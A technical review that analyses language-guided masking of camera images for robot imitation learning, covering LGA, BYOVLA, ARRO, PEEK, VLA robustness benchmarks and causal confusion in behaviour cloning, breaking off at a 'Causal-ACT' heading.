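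The placement target gives some reason to doubt the main text. In fetching tasks the arm has to put the object on a pallet, but GPT-4's list for "bring me the heart" contains only hearts, so the mask hides the pallet. A policy that sees only the mask can still succeed if the pallet is in the same place in every scene, because it can memorise the location. Peng and colleagues call the pallet a "fixed goal object", which may mean that it never moved. If it did move, the policy must have had the colour image too.

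A policy trained only on the mask loses whatever GPT-4 wrongly excludes. If the policy also receives the colour image, it can still learn to use what the mask leaves out. In the shorter version, Peng and colleagues gave this as their reason for keeping both inputs. They noted that a policy trained on the mask alone "requires that the abstraction preserve all task-relevant information", and called using both more conservative.

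GPT-4's errors make it possible to estimate how much a mask-only policy would lose. For "bring me a consonant with a warm color on it", GPT-4 selected 21 of the 48 textures on the corrected reference list. Suppose the test scenes draw the target's texture evenly from those 48, and the mask comes from GPT-4's list, as the method prescribes. The target is then visible in about 44% of scenes. In the other 56% the mask is blank or shows only a distractor. A policy gives the same answer to every blank mask, so it reaches the right one of four locations at most a quarter of the time. Its expected success rate is therefore at most

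$$0.44 + 0.56 \times 0.25 = 0.58$$

The same calculation gives a limit of 0.75 for "something to drink water out of", where GPT-4 left out one of three object types. A policy with access to the colour image could exceed both limits. Success rates for these two tasks would therefore help show which design the researchers used, but the paper reports only an average over all tasks.

### Thirteen tasks in the simulator

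The main experiment has nine fetching tasks, two rotation tasks and two in which the arm sweeps a block without touching a pan or a line. The fetching tasks range from "red heart", which leaves little to interpret, to "something from a typical kitchen". For each task, Peng and colleagues trained a policy from scratch on 10 to 50 demonstrations. A scripted expert in the simulator produced the demonstrations, so they have none of a human operator's hesitations and detours. The researchers tested each policy in 20 scenes and counted a trial as a success if the arm performed the right action on the right object and ended within a set distance of the goal.

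Three methods use masks: LGA, LGA-HILL and a condition called Human, in which people write the whole list themselves. All three had higher average success rates than GCBC-DART and GCBC-SEG at every number of demonstrations. The paper plots the averages as curves without printing their values, so the exact size of the advantage isn't available. In the ICLR version by Peng and colleagues, the labels on the chart's success axis stop at 0.8, which suggests that even the best average stayed below 1.

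Random variation is a minor concern for these averages but a larger one for single tasks. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, a test in 20 scenes will usually give a result within 22 percentage points of that rate. Averaging over 13 tasks raises the number of scenes to 260 and narrows the margin to about 6 points. These margins cover only random variation in the test scenes. Training the same network again can also give a different policy, and the paper doesn't state how many times the researchers trained each one. Its only reported significance test concerns the time people spent on the lists.

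The comparison with GCBC-SEG is good evidence that selection helps. Both methods had perfect outlines from the simulator, but GCBC-SEG had no information about which outlines mattered, and it did worse. The outlines alone therefore don't explain LGA's advantage, although its masks do depend on them and a real robot doesn't have them.

GCBC-DART suits the problem less well. The noise in DART is meant to help when small errors add up over a long movement and take the robot into situations the expert never visited. A fetching task in this simulator takes one action, so errors have little chance to add up. The scenes vary in the type, texture and position of the objects, so randomly recolouring the objects in the training images would have been a more natural way to strengthen the baseline.

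GPT-4's mistakes can matter even though LGA and LGA-HILL nearly tie, because an average over 13 tasks can hide a serious failure in one of them. Under the mask-only design, a perfect list for the consonant task would raise the limit on that task from 58% to 100%, but the average would rise by only about 3 points, which is less than the margin of error.

### Which scenes the baselines trained on

In the thirteen-task experiment, Peng and colleagues also drew the targets for the training scenes from the list that defines the mask, and they added a random distractor to each scene. For "bring me the heart", GPT-4's list includes all 83 printed textures, so the hearts in 50 demonstrations can have dozens of different textures. A longer or shorter list would have changed both the scenes and the demonstrations.

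The baselines have no list, and the paper doesn't state which scenes they trained on or where those scenes came from. The closest it comes is a footnote explaining that the researchers counted no user time for GCBC, although in practice a user would have to specify the starting scene for every demonstration.

How to interpret the result depends on which scenes the baselines trained on. If they trained on the same scenes as LGA, the performance gap reflects the difference in inputs. If their scenes came from the researchers' own reference lists, which also generated the test scenes, the baselines had an advantage, which would make LGA's better performance more impressive. But if they trained on a narrower set, such as only red and blue hearts, LGA may have performed better partly because its training data were more varied. In that case, a user could get some of the benefit without a mask by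 asking a language model which objects to include in the demonstrations.

Comparing LGA with Human and LGA-HILL doesn't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the scenes, because changing the list changes both. The missing experiment is to train a policy on colour images from exactly the scenes generated from GPT-4's list, with the same demonstrations, and compare it with LGA.

A smaller problem is that one entry in the reference lists behind the test scenes looks like a copying error. The main text words one rotation task as "something I can put food in", but the appendix words it as "something to drink water out of". The appendix also allows only four textures for this task, all red and the same four as for the red heart, though neither instruction gives a reason to require red. If the test scenes followed the printed list, this task tested hardly any variation in texture.

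### New textures and extra objects

Two further experiments avoid the uncertainty about training scenes, because all the policies trained on 50 demonstrations from the same set of scenes. The first tests how the policies handle changes to the scene in four tasks: fetching a heart, fetching a letter, rotating a bowl, and sweeping a block past an obstacle. In training, the relevant objects have only some of the possible textures. In the 20 test scenes, either the textures are new or an extra distractor lies on the table. In the shorter version, Peng and colleagues list the heart textures, which were red, green and blue in training and yellow, tiger-patterned and rainbow-coloured in testing.

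LGA and LGA-S both did better than GCBC-DART. For a mask-only policy, this result follows almost entirely from the definition of the mask. A red heart and a yellow heart in the same place produce identical masks, because GPT-4's list for "heart" includes every texture and the simulator's outlines are exact. The policy therefore outputs the same action for both, so if it can fetch the red heart, it can fetch the yellow one. The test confirms that GPT-4 correctly treats colour as irrelevant to "bring me the heart", but changing the colour doesn't make the task any harder for the policy.

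An extra distractor also leaves the mask unchanged if GPT-4 excluded it, which isn't always the case. In the shorter version, Peng and colleagues drew the extra object at random from the full range of features. Seven of the 29 object types are letters, so if all types were equally likely and the researchers didn't filter the draw, about 24% of the extra objects in the letter task were also letters. The mask would then show two white shapes where the policy had trained on one. Either letter satisfies the request, but the policy has no rule for choosing between them, and it would miss both if it aimed somewhere in between.

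LGA-S did better than GCBC-DART, even though its colour image changes when the heart turns from red to yellow, so its design doesn't guarantee the same action. The network likely learned to follow the mask because it marked the right object in every training scene and was an easier cue than anything in the colour image. Peng and colleagues attribute their policies' robustness to an abstraction that already excludes irrelevant features, but LGA-S still received those features, so highlighting the target was apparently enough to beat the baseline. Comparing LGA with LGA-S would show whether removing the other features helps further, although the paper again prints no values for the difference.

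The published chart omits GCBC-SEG, which might have coped well because it has access to outlines, and a heart keeps its outline when its colour changes. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much of LGA's advantage over GCBC-DART in this experiment came from GPT-4's selection and how much from perfect outlines. The chart also combines the results for new textures and extra distractors within each task, so it doesn't show which change hurt the baseline more. In the shorter version, Peng and colleagues plotted the two changes separately for hearts and letters, and LGA did better than ordinary GCBC under both.

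### An instruction that no training example contained

The second experiment tests new instructions. Each training scene contains one of two objects, such as a tomato or an apple, along with the instruction to fetch it. Each test scene contains both objects, and the policy receives the familiar instructions, "Bring me a tomato" and "Bring me an apple", and the new instruction "Bring me a fruit". One similar task involves rotating something that can hold food, and another involves sweeping while avoiding a utensil. Each task had 50 training demonstrations and 20 test cases. LGA and LGA-S again did better than GCBC-DART and LGA-L.

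The training scenes contained only one object to fetch, so the right action was always to fetch it, whatever the user said. GCBC-DART could therefore reach a low loss without connecting the word "tomato" to anything in the image, but it needed that connection in test scenes with two objects. LGA gets the connection from GPT-4, which hides the apple when the user asks for a tomato, so that the test scene resembles a training scene. The experiment shows an advantage for users who can't provide varied demonstrations. It doesn't show that GCBC would fail if its training scenes contained both objects and the instruction determined which one to fetch.

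"Bring me a fruit" is also an awkward test for LGA itself. Apples and tomatoes are both botanically fruits, so if GPT-4 accepts both, the mask shows two white shapes and the instruction gives no reason to prefer one. Peng and colleagues don't explain which choice counts as correct. Their chart labels the task "ripe fruit", which could be a different request with only one right answer. The simulator's 29 listed object types include no fruit, so the researchers must have added objects for this experiment, but the paper doesn't describe them.

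The shorter version has a cleaner test, with one clear right answer. Peng and colleagues trained the policy on scenes with either a bowl or a star, then tested it with both on the table and a new instruction, "Bring me something I can find in a typical kitchen." Only the bowl fits, so the mask shows only that object. They report that LGA strongly outperformed GCBC on familiar and new instructions.

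The chart in the published version appears to average results across the familiar and new requests. If the three requests were equally common, a policy that failed on every request for "a fruit" could still succeed 67% of the time. The high bars for LGA are therefore consistent with good performance on new instructions, but they would establish it only if they were clearly above two thirds.

### One demonstration on a real robot

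The trials on Spot used camera images instead of the simulator's perfect outlines. In one task, the robot picked up fruit from a table, carried it to a person and dropped it into their hand. In the other, it picked up a drink, carried it to a recycling bin and dropped it in. An operator demonstrated each task once by remote control. For the tests, Peng and colleagues changed the scene, for example by replacing a soda can with a water bottle and adding distractors such as brushes and drills.

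The researchers report that the policies completed both tasks "consistently", but they don't give the number of trials, a success rate or a comparison with another method. The trials show that segmentation, captioning, selection and masking can run together on a physical robot, but they are much weaker evidence that the policy learned to use the mask.

The policy had little data to learn from. To reduce delays and simplify data collection, Peng and colleagues had it predict the entire sequence of actions from the first image, so a single demonstration provides one image and one sequence. A network can fit that pair perfectly by ignoring the image and always repeating the recorded sequence. If the water bottle stood where the soda can had been, a robot that did this would pick up the bottle and throw it away without any help from the mask. The paper mentions new targets and new distractors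 but doesn't state whether the target also moved. A trial with the bottle in a new place and a drill where the can had been would show whether the policy follows the mask or replays the demonstration.

Most of the failures on Spot came from bad captions, which would have left the target out of the image given to a mask-only policy. Such failures can't happen in the simulator, so the success rates there probably overstate how well LGA would do with a camera.

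## Masking images for large pretrained robot policies

LGA trained a small network from scratch for each task, but many robot projects now start from a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained policy that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. Developers train a VLA on recordings from many robots and laboratories, then often fine-tune it on demonstrations from the robot that will use it. Two common examples are Octo, with 93 million parameters, and OpenVLA, with 7 billion. Both learned from parts of Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot episodes.

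A large pretrained policy may already have learned that the tablecloth doesn't matter, in which case a mask would add little. The mask could even do harm, because a scene with most of its pixels blacked out looks unlike anything in the recordings the policy was trained on.

### How far success falls when the scene changes

Researchers usually test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its test scenes are the training scenes with tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will work in new scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates for five of them, in percent.

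| Policy | Unchanged | New background | Changed layout | New camera view | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 39.4 | 0.3 | 30.2 |

Across all ten models, the average loss was 23 percentage points for new backgrounds, 30 for changed layouts, 62 for new camera views and 60 for new starting poses of the arm. A mask that hides irrelevant objects and surfaces can help with the background and part of the layout problem. It can't undo a camera move, because the relevant objects also change place and shape in the image.

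The benchmark's layout test mixes extra objects with moved targets. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, five of the models, including π0, performed only slightly worse with extra objects but much worse when the target moved.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero when the target was moved more than 0.2 units. A newer model, π0.5, sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where it had stood and closed its gripper on air. Masking the clutter would not help a policy that moves to a memorised location.

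The instruction also had surprisingly little influence. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate dropped to nearly zero.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, attribute such failures to how large robot datasets are collected. Each laboratory records a few tasks in a few rooms, so the room and camera angle are enough to identify the task. In one test, they fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the robot the second instruction at viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

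They also calculate how strong this link is in a simple case. Suppose a dataset combines two equally large collections that share no camera views and no object positions, and that within each collection the two vary independently. The normalised mutual information between view and position, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other, is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of view and position within both collections. With a single view and a single position per collection, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. With four views and four positions in each, all equally likely, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the value falls to 1/3. With sixteen of each, it falls only to 1/5. Overlap between the collections weakens the link further, so filming the same tasks in several rooms would help more than adding another million episodes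 from separate rooms. A mask can hide the room, but the objects left in the image still reveal the camera angle.

Newer models lose less performance on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training for the LIBERO-Plus tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall, 2.1 points above π0.5. With changed backgrounds it reaches 94.1%, and π0.5 scores higher. On this benchmark, hiding the background can now add only a few points to the best policies' scores.

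### Editing only what disturbs the policy

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, present BYOVLA, short for Bring Your Own VLA. It edits the camera images before they reach the policy, without changing the policy's weights. GPT-4o receives the first image, the instruction and five worked examples, and lists the objects and background areas that are irrelevant to the task. A segmentation model then locates those regions.

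Unlike LGA, BYOVLA asks which features to remove, so an object that GPT-4o overlooks stays in the image as a wrong inclusion.

BYOVLA doesn't edit everything on GPT-4o's list. It first measures whether each region affects what the policy does, by blurring an object or adding noise to a patch of background and comparing the policy's predicted movements before and after. With only the gripper's position counted, as in the experiments, the score for region $r$ is essentially

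$$\Delta(r) = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t^{k}-\tilde{x}_t^{k}\rVert$$

The policy predicts $T$ steps at once, and the system draws $K$ predictions from each image. In the $k$-th prediction, $x_t^k$ is the displacement at step $t$ with the original image, and $\tilde{x}_t^k$ is the displacement with the altered image. If the score for an object reaches 2 mm, an inpainting model replaces the object with plausible surroundings. For the background, the threshold is 1 mm, and the system tries neutral colours until the score drops below it.

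One trial shows why the researchers preferred few edits. Octo had to put a carrot on a yellow plate, with an orange, a blue towel, a knife, a cup and a doughnut nearby. BYOVLA painted over the towel, the orange and the doughnut, and the robot succeeded. A version without the sensitivity test also painted over the knife and the cup, and the robot failed. Hancock and colleagues suggest that a kitchen cleared of every loose object was unfamiliar to Octo because its training scenes contained clutter. Inpainting also leaves artefacts, so editing fewer regions reduces them.

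The sensitivity test reduces the number of edits but requires extra computation. Testing five distractors with five samples per image takes 25 predictions from altered images, plus those from the original. Octo's predictions also vary randomly, so a region that has no effect can still score above zero.

Without distractors, Octo succeeded in 67% of trials. Distractors lowered this by 40%, apparently meaning percentage points. BYOVLA restored the rate to about its original level, but painting over everything on the list without the sensitivity test did not. OpenVLA's success rate at putting an eggplant in a pot fell from 100% to 60% with distractors. Both versions regained 20 to 25 points, so the sensitivity test made no clear difference for OpenVLA. With object distractors, each method had 30 trials on Octo but only 15 on OpenVLA, where a single trial changes the success rate by almost 7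 points.

Hancock and colleagues chose distractors that were realistic but also weakened the policies, so these losses don't measure how much ordinary clutter hurts performance. They also adapted the method to their test kitchen. They lowered the threshold for objects from 5 mm, which they had calculated from 60 recorded scenes, to 2 mm after a few trials in their own set-up. The five examples they gave GPT-4o all came from the same toy kitchen. A user in a different home would have to repeat some of this work.

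The sensitivity test does not help if GPT-4o mistakenly lists an object that the task needs. A working policy should respond strongly to the carrot it has to pick up, so a carrot on the list would get a high score and be removed from the image.

### Replacing the rest of the scene

In *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)*, Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues (2025) remove much more. Their system keeps the gripper and the task's objects and replaces everything else with plain black or a coloured grid. A detector finds complex objects by name. Detectors tend to miss robot grippers, so a segmentation model first divides the image into numbered regions, and GPT-4o picks the numbers on the gripper's fingers. GPT-4o can also pick out simple objects by their relation to other objects, such as "the blue cube that is farther from the yellow cube". A tracking model then follows the chosen regions through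 the episode.

The paper's claim of robustness without retraining applies only to the vision models that make the mask. The researchers trained or fine-tuned each policy on demonstrations masked in the same way. The policies included Octo, OpenVLA and Diffusion Policy, a smaller policy trained separately for each task. The table gives success rates for picking up a cube, in percent.

| Policy and test scene | No mask | Black background | Grid background |
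|---|---|---|---|
| Octo, familiar real scene | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| OpenVLA, familiar real scene | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Octo, altered real scene | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| OpenVLA, altered real scene | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| OpenVLA, trained on real images, tested in simulation | 0 | 16 | 22 |
| OpenVLA, trained and tested in simulation | 14 | 50 | 51 |
| Diffusion Policy, trained and tested in simulation | 95 | 15 | 100 |

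Masking lowered the success of both pretrained policies in the familiar real scene, but only the masked policies succeeded in the altered scene. Whether masking improves overall success therefore depends on how often the scene changes. If a share $q$ of the robot's scenes are altered, the unmasked OpenVLA succeeds in $0.6(1-q)$ of its trials and the masked one in 0.4, so masking helps when more than a third of the scenes are altered. For Octo with the grid, the threshold is a fifth.

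These figures are rough because the familiar real scene had only ten trials per policy. The masked policies also have exactly the same rates in the altered real scene as in the familiar one. Perfect masking could explain this, but so could using one set of trials twice, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the trials were separate.

The grid made little difference to OpenVLA, but in simulation it raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 15% with a black background to 100%. Mirjalili and colleagues designed the grid as a visual reference and suggest that masking can discard useful cues. The table edge and the wall may help a policy judge where its gripper is, but a language model answering questions about the task would probably not list them because they are irrelevant to the request.

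In simulation, masking raised OpenVLA's success rate from 14% to 50% even though the scene hadn't changed, which the paper doesn't explain. Masking therefore doesn't always lower a VLA's success rate in a familiar scene.

Mirjalili and colleagues also tested whether ARRO could push the correct one of two blue cubes. It did much better than the unmasked Diffusion Policy, which often went for the wrong cube or switched between them. But that policy, as the paper defines it, receives only images, so nothing in its input indicated which cube the user meant. The test is good evidence that GPT-4o can identify the cube from the user's description and convey the choice through the mask, but it doesn't show that a mask helps a policy that takes the instruction as input.

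### Masks combined with a drawn path

BYOVLA and ARRO both use an off-the-shelf model to decide what matters, whereas *PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters for the purpose. Given an image and an instruction, the model predicts a path for the gripper and a set of points that mark what is relevant. The system draws the path in red, reveals a small square around each point and blacks out the rest. The policy then trains on these altered images.

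Zhang and colleagues derived the training labels for those points from movement. They tracked a grid of points through each recorded video, discarded any that moved less than 5% of the image size and labeled the rest as relevant. They also kept the places where moving objects ended up, so that the policy could see where to put things down. This method labeled 148,000 recorded trajectories without human annotators, but it equates relevance with motion. In a good demonstration of "sweep the block without touching the pan", the pan never moves, so it would be labeled as background unless it was close to something that did move.

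A simulated cube-stacking experiment tested the path and the mask separately and together. The policy, 3DDA, uses depth as well as colour images. It succeeded in 33.5% of trials with neither aid, 52.8% with only the path, 65.6% with only the mask and 73.6% with both. The mask helped more than the path because it removed a third cube that the policy could confuse with the two it had to stack. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper that masking helps on its own, although 3DDA is not a large VLA.

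For π0, which has 3.5 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues tested only the combination of mask and path. They fine-tuned the model on public recordings and tried it on their own robot, with a different table, objects and wall. Over three basic tasks, success rose from 33% to 67%. With clutter added, it rose from 20% to 40%, or from three successes to six in 15 trials (five per task). We can't tell how much of either gain came from the mask.

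The paper's most striking figure is a 41.4-fold improvement for 3DDA on a real robot after training in simulation, but the unaided policy succeeded only once in 55 trials. The table of success rates in clutter also has the same numbers as the table of partial credit, including rates such as 10% and 70% that are impossible with five trials. The improvement was probably large, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

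In the same trials, ARRO's masks didn't raise π0's overall success. On tasks that needed outside knowledge, such as giving a banana to a named celebrity, they lowered its average partial credit from 0.30 to 0.08. Zhang and colleagues blame the object detector, which often chose the wrong objects in clutter and almost never found the gripper. The comparison may be unfair to ARRO. Zhang and colleagues describe their version as using the detector for both the objects and the gripper, but Mirjalili and colleagues had GPT-4o find the gripper because detectors tend to miss it. ARRO's original tests also used brightly coloured fingers that were easy to segment. Most robots don't have such fingers, so the result still matters for anyone who wants to use this kind of system.

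### Delays and lost objects

The models that choose the regions are slower than the robot policies. In BYOVLA, GPT-4o takes up to three seconds, and finding, testing and editing the regions takes about two more seconds with Octo, which alone produces 13 outputs per second. Hancock and colleagues accept this delay because they select regions and test sensitivity only once, at the start. Repeating the test throughout the episode brought no benefit, though nothing in their scenes moved except the robot and the objects it handled.

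Zhang and colleagues' model takes 4 to 6 seconds per query on a consumer graphics card, and the system queries it every 25 to 32 steps. Between queries, the same squares stay unmasked. If a person nudged the carrot out of its square, the carrot would be blacked out in the policy's input until the next query. Shorter intervals would reduce this risk but make the robot stop more often.

ARRO updates its mask in every frame, so it handles motion better. In one example, it found a doll again after the arm and a plush toy had temporarily covered it. Every relevant object must still be visible at the start, so an object that comes out of a drawer halfway through would stay hidden. The mask also doesn't remove the effects of a lighting change, which alters how the visible objects look.

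Chaining models together also introduces errors. In the eggplant test, GPT-4o often failed to list the silver lids on the stove, so they stayed in the image. The segmentation model may also fail to find something that GPT-4o did list, which leaves that distractor in view too. ARRO and PEEK start with everything hidden, so the policy can't see any object they miss.

### When the background carries information

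The most direct evidence against heavy masking comes from *VLA-Trace* (2026), which altered parts of the images that VLAs receive and measured the effect. Masking the background reduced average success for every model tested. For π0.5, hiding either the target or the gripper reduced success far more than masking the background did. The policies saw masked images only at test time, so the results don't rule out masking during training as well, but they do suggest that policies use the scene's layout to guide their movements. This is consistent with the results from ARRO's grid.

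Several newer systems avoid black backgrounds. Song and colleagues use a parser to identify the relevant objects from the command, then replace each distractor with background and leave the policy unchanged. In *LENS* (2026), a vision-language model selects the relevant objects, and a generative model repaints the scene without the others before π0.5 acts. The LENS test used exact object outlines from the simulator, so it doesn't account for the detection errors that caused problems for ARRO in Zhang and colleagues' trials. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) instead fine-tunes the VLA on images with the clutter suppressed, so that the altered images resemble its training data.

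*DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole image but weakens the less relevant patches inside the network. A module added to the policy estimates each patch's relevance from the instruction and the image, so no outside model has to draw a mask. With OpenVLA-OFT, this raised success modestly, from 96.6% to 98.0% on the familiar scenes of LIBERO and from 69.6% to 72.6% on LIBERO-Plus.

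Varied training data helped more on the same benchmark. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 simulated demonstrations with varied scenes, and success on LIBERO-Plus reached 79.5%, compared with 67.9% for their baseline. Most of the improvement was on changes that a mask can't address. Success with new camera views rose by 37 points, while success with new backgrounds, already at 91%, rose by only 3. A simulator can easily produce such variety, but on a real robot someone would have to move the camera and record the demonstrations again.

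## Whether discarding features reduces causal confusion

A higher success rate in altered scenes shows that a mask helped the robot, but not that the robot stopped relying on misleading features. Peng and colleagues claim that LGA reduces spurious correlations because its masks, unlike raw pixels, highlight what matters for the goal. Whether this is true depends on where the misleading feature comes from. It may be a separate object that happened to be present when the expert acted, an attribute of an object the task needs (such as the target's colour), or an effect of the action (like the brake light).

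### Objects, attributes and effects

Suppose a drill lies just to the left of the orange in every demonstration. A policy can then succeed by reaching to the right of the drill, but it will fail once someone moves the drill. A mask that hides the drill prevents this, however often the two objects appeared together. The best argument for using a language model here is that GPT-4 isn't given the demonstrations, so a coincidence in them can't affect its choice. It excludes the drill because a drill isn't a fruit.

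If every heart in the training scenes is red and nothing else is, a policy that goes to the red object does as well in training as one that goes to the heart. Hiding the other objects doesn't solve this, because the heart's pixels still show its colour. The mask has to remove the heart's colour too. LGA's silhouettes do this, but BYOVLA, ARRO and PEEK leave the target in its original colours, so a policy trained on their images can still learn to look for red. Silhouettes also remove details that the task may need, such as the label that shows which way to turn a jar. A state vector avoids this tradeoff if colour has its own entry, because the mask can drop the colour and keep the rest.

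A feature that is an effect of the action is harder to handle. A language model asked what a driver needs to pay attention to could reasonably include the dashboard, which shows the speed and any warnings. Similarly, a robot's policy often needs the gripper's state as an input, because a closed gripper helps indicate that the robot is holding the object. But the gripper is closed because of an earlier action, and in a smooth demonstration the next action usually resembles the last one, so the gripper's state can also predict the next action.

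A language model should therefore judge whether the expert would have acted differently if a feature had been different and everything else had stayed the same, not whether the feature is related to the task. Changing the brake light would not have changed the expert's action, and a current language model would probably get this right if asked. But the expert's action sometimes does depend on the gripper's state, and a binary mask can't keep that state while removing what it reveals about the last action.

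Sometimes no object in the image represents the information that would need to be masked. For example, if the policy receives two consecutive images, the change in the arm's position between them reveals the previous action.

### Which of these LGA's tests cover

LGA's test with new textures covers causal confusion over an object's attributes, because a policy could learn to find the hearts by the few colours they had in training.

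The test with an extra distractor shows whether a new object disturbs the policy, but not whether the policy had learned to rely on an object that always accompanied the target. In the training scenes that Peng and colleagues describe, the distractor is a random object in a random place, so it can't indicate where the target is. To test for such reliance, the researchers could have placed a drill beside the target in every training scene and somewhere else in the test scenes. The result would be most informative for LGA-S, which also receives the colour image.

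LGA's experiments provide no evidence about features that are effects of the action, such as the brake light. Its policies decide everything from a single image, so they have no previous action to copy, and GPT-4 never had to judge a feature of this kind.

### Policies that copy their last action

In what researchers call the copycat problem, a policy predicts the next action from the previous one and neglects the current scene. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings better than one that didn't. But when driving in the game, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

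Many robot policies avoid the problem by having no memory. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most VLAs use only the current time step, partly because policies with long histories can learn to rely on cues that don't cause the right action. But a policy without memory can't keep count of what it has already done.

*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing language-guided selection in this case. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons that change places in every episode. The robot has to know how many digits it has entered, which the current image doesn't show. A policy with a window of past images learned to track this count on the expert's recordings, but tracked it much less well on its own runs, where it made mistakes the expert never made.

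Mark and colleagues then trained the image encoder to predict the number of buttons pressed, which was the information the policy needed. Predictions improved on unseen expert recordings, but success at entering the password fell from 56% to 19%. The researchers conclude that the recordings covered too few of the histories a robot can encounter. Language-guided methods could fail in the same way, because directing a learner to the right information doesn't ensure that it infers that information from the right cues.

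Mark and colleagues' method, BPP, replaces the full history with a few key frames detected by a vision-language model. In the password task, these are the moments when the robot presses a button. A robot that misses the button twice before pressing it therefore has the same key frames as one that presses it on the first attempt. On four real-world tasks, they report success rates 70% higher than the best alternative's.

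BPP shows that selecting key frames from the past can reduce causal confusion without giving up memory. Each task comes with its own criterion for a key frame, and the model only has to recognise when that event happens, so the result doesn't show that a language model can tell a cause from an effect. A direct test would put the previous action on the list of candidate features and record whether the model keeps it.

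The importance of such a test depends on the learner. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small network could predict each action from the one before it. Actions from policies trained by regression, as in behaviour cloning with a squared loss, were more predictable than the expert's, which is a sign of copying. Actions from diffusion policies, which gradually remove noise from a random sequence to produce actions, were much less predictable than the expert's. These policies made too little use of their past actions. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones improved performance, so hiding past actions from every policy would be a mistake. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), which compares close to 200 policies, finds that longer histories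 do limited harm with a suitable network and enough data.

*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies also rely too heavily on the robot's measurements of its own body, such as the arm's position, and so overfit to the recorded movements. Without these measurements, average success rose from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. The result may not carry over to other set-ups, because these policies predicted movements relative to the gripper and had two wide-angle wrist cameras to supply the missing information. A language model would have good reason to call the arm's position relevant, even though these policies did better without it.

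### Finding the causes by trial

Before language models were used for this, de Haan and colleagues looked for the right features by experiment. They first showed why recordings alone weren't enough. In MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, they added the previous action to the two variables that the expert used. The previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's action, while the two variables shared 0.38 and 0.71. A selector that ranks features by how well they predict the action would therefore choose the previous action over one of the real causes.

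A standard statistical remedy is to measure how much information each variable adds once the preceding state and action are known. All three variables added less than 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of them was a cause. The check fails because the preceding state and action almost entirely determine the car's current state.

The researchers therefore trained a single policy to work with every possible mask. If $G$ is a list of ones and zeros over the $n$ state variables, the policy is

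$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets the hidden variables to zero. The network $f_\phi$ also receives the mask $G$, so it can distinguish a hidden variable from one whose value is zero. Training draws a new random mask each time, so one network can act under any of the $2^n$ masks. The remaining problem is to choose among them.

One way to choose a mask, which sets the variables the policy can use, is to run the policy with one mask for an episode and record the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable contributes to the reward, and later masks are more likely to keep the variables with high estimates. A mask that keeps the brake light would earn a low reward. The other way is to find the states where the policy's action varies most between masks, ask the expert for the right action there, and favour the masks that predict it.

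Running the policy worked better. In MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it found the correct variables after tens of episodes. Another method that learns by acting in the environment needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. Expert queries also found the correct variables in both tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. In three Atari games, running the policy helped, but expert queries didn't. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

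The method needs variables that each describe one thing. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar variables by a random rotation, the score fell from −140 to −165 after expert queries and from −137 to −145 after trial runs. For the Atari games, they had to train a separate network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. A language-guided method gets separate features more easily, because objects already have names.

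*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) presents a procedure for masking variables that requires neither a reward nor queries to the expert. It proves that, under certain conditions, the procedure never masks a variable that affects the expert's actions. No language-model selector has a comparable guarantee.

### Causal-ACT

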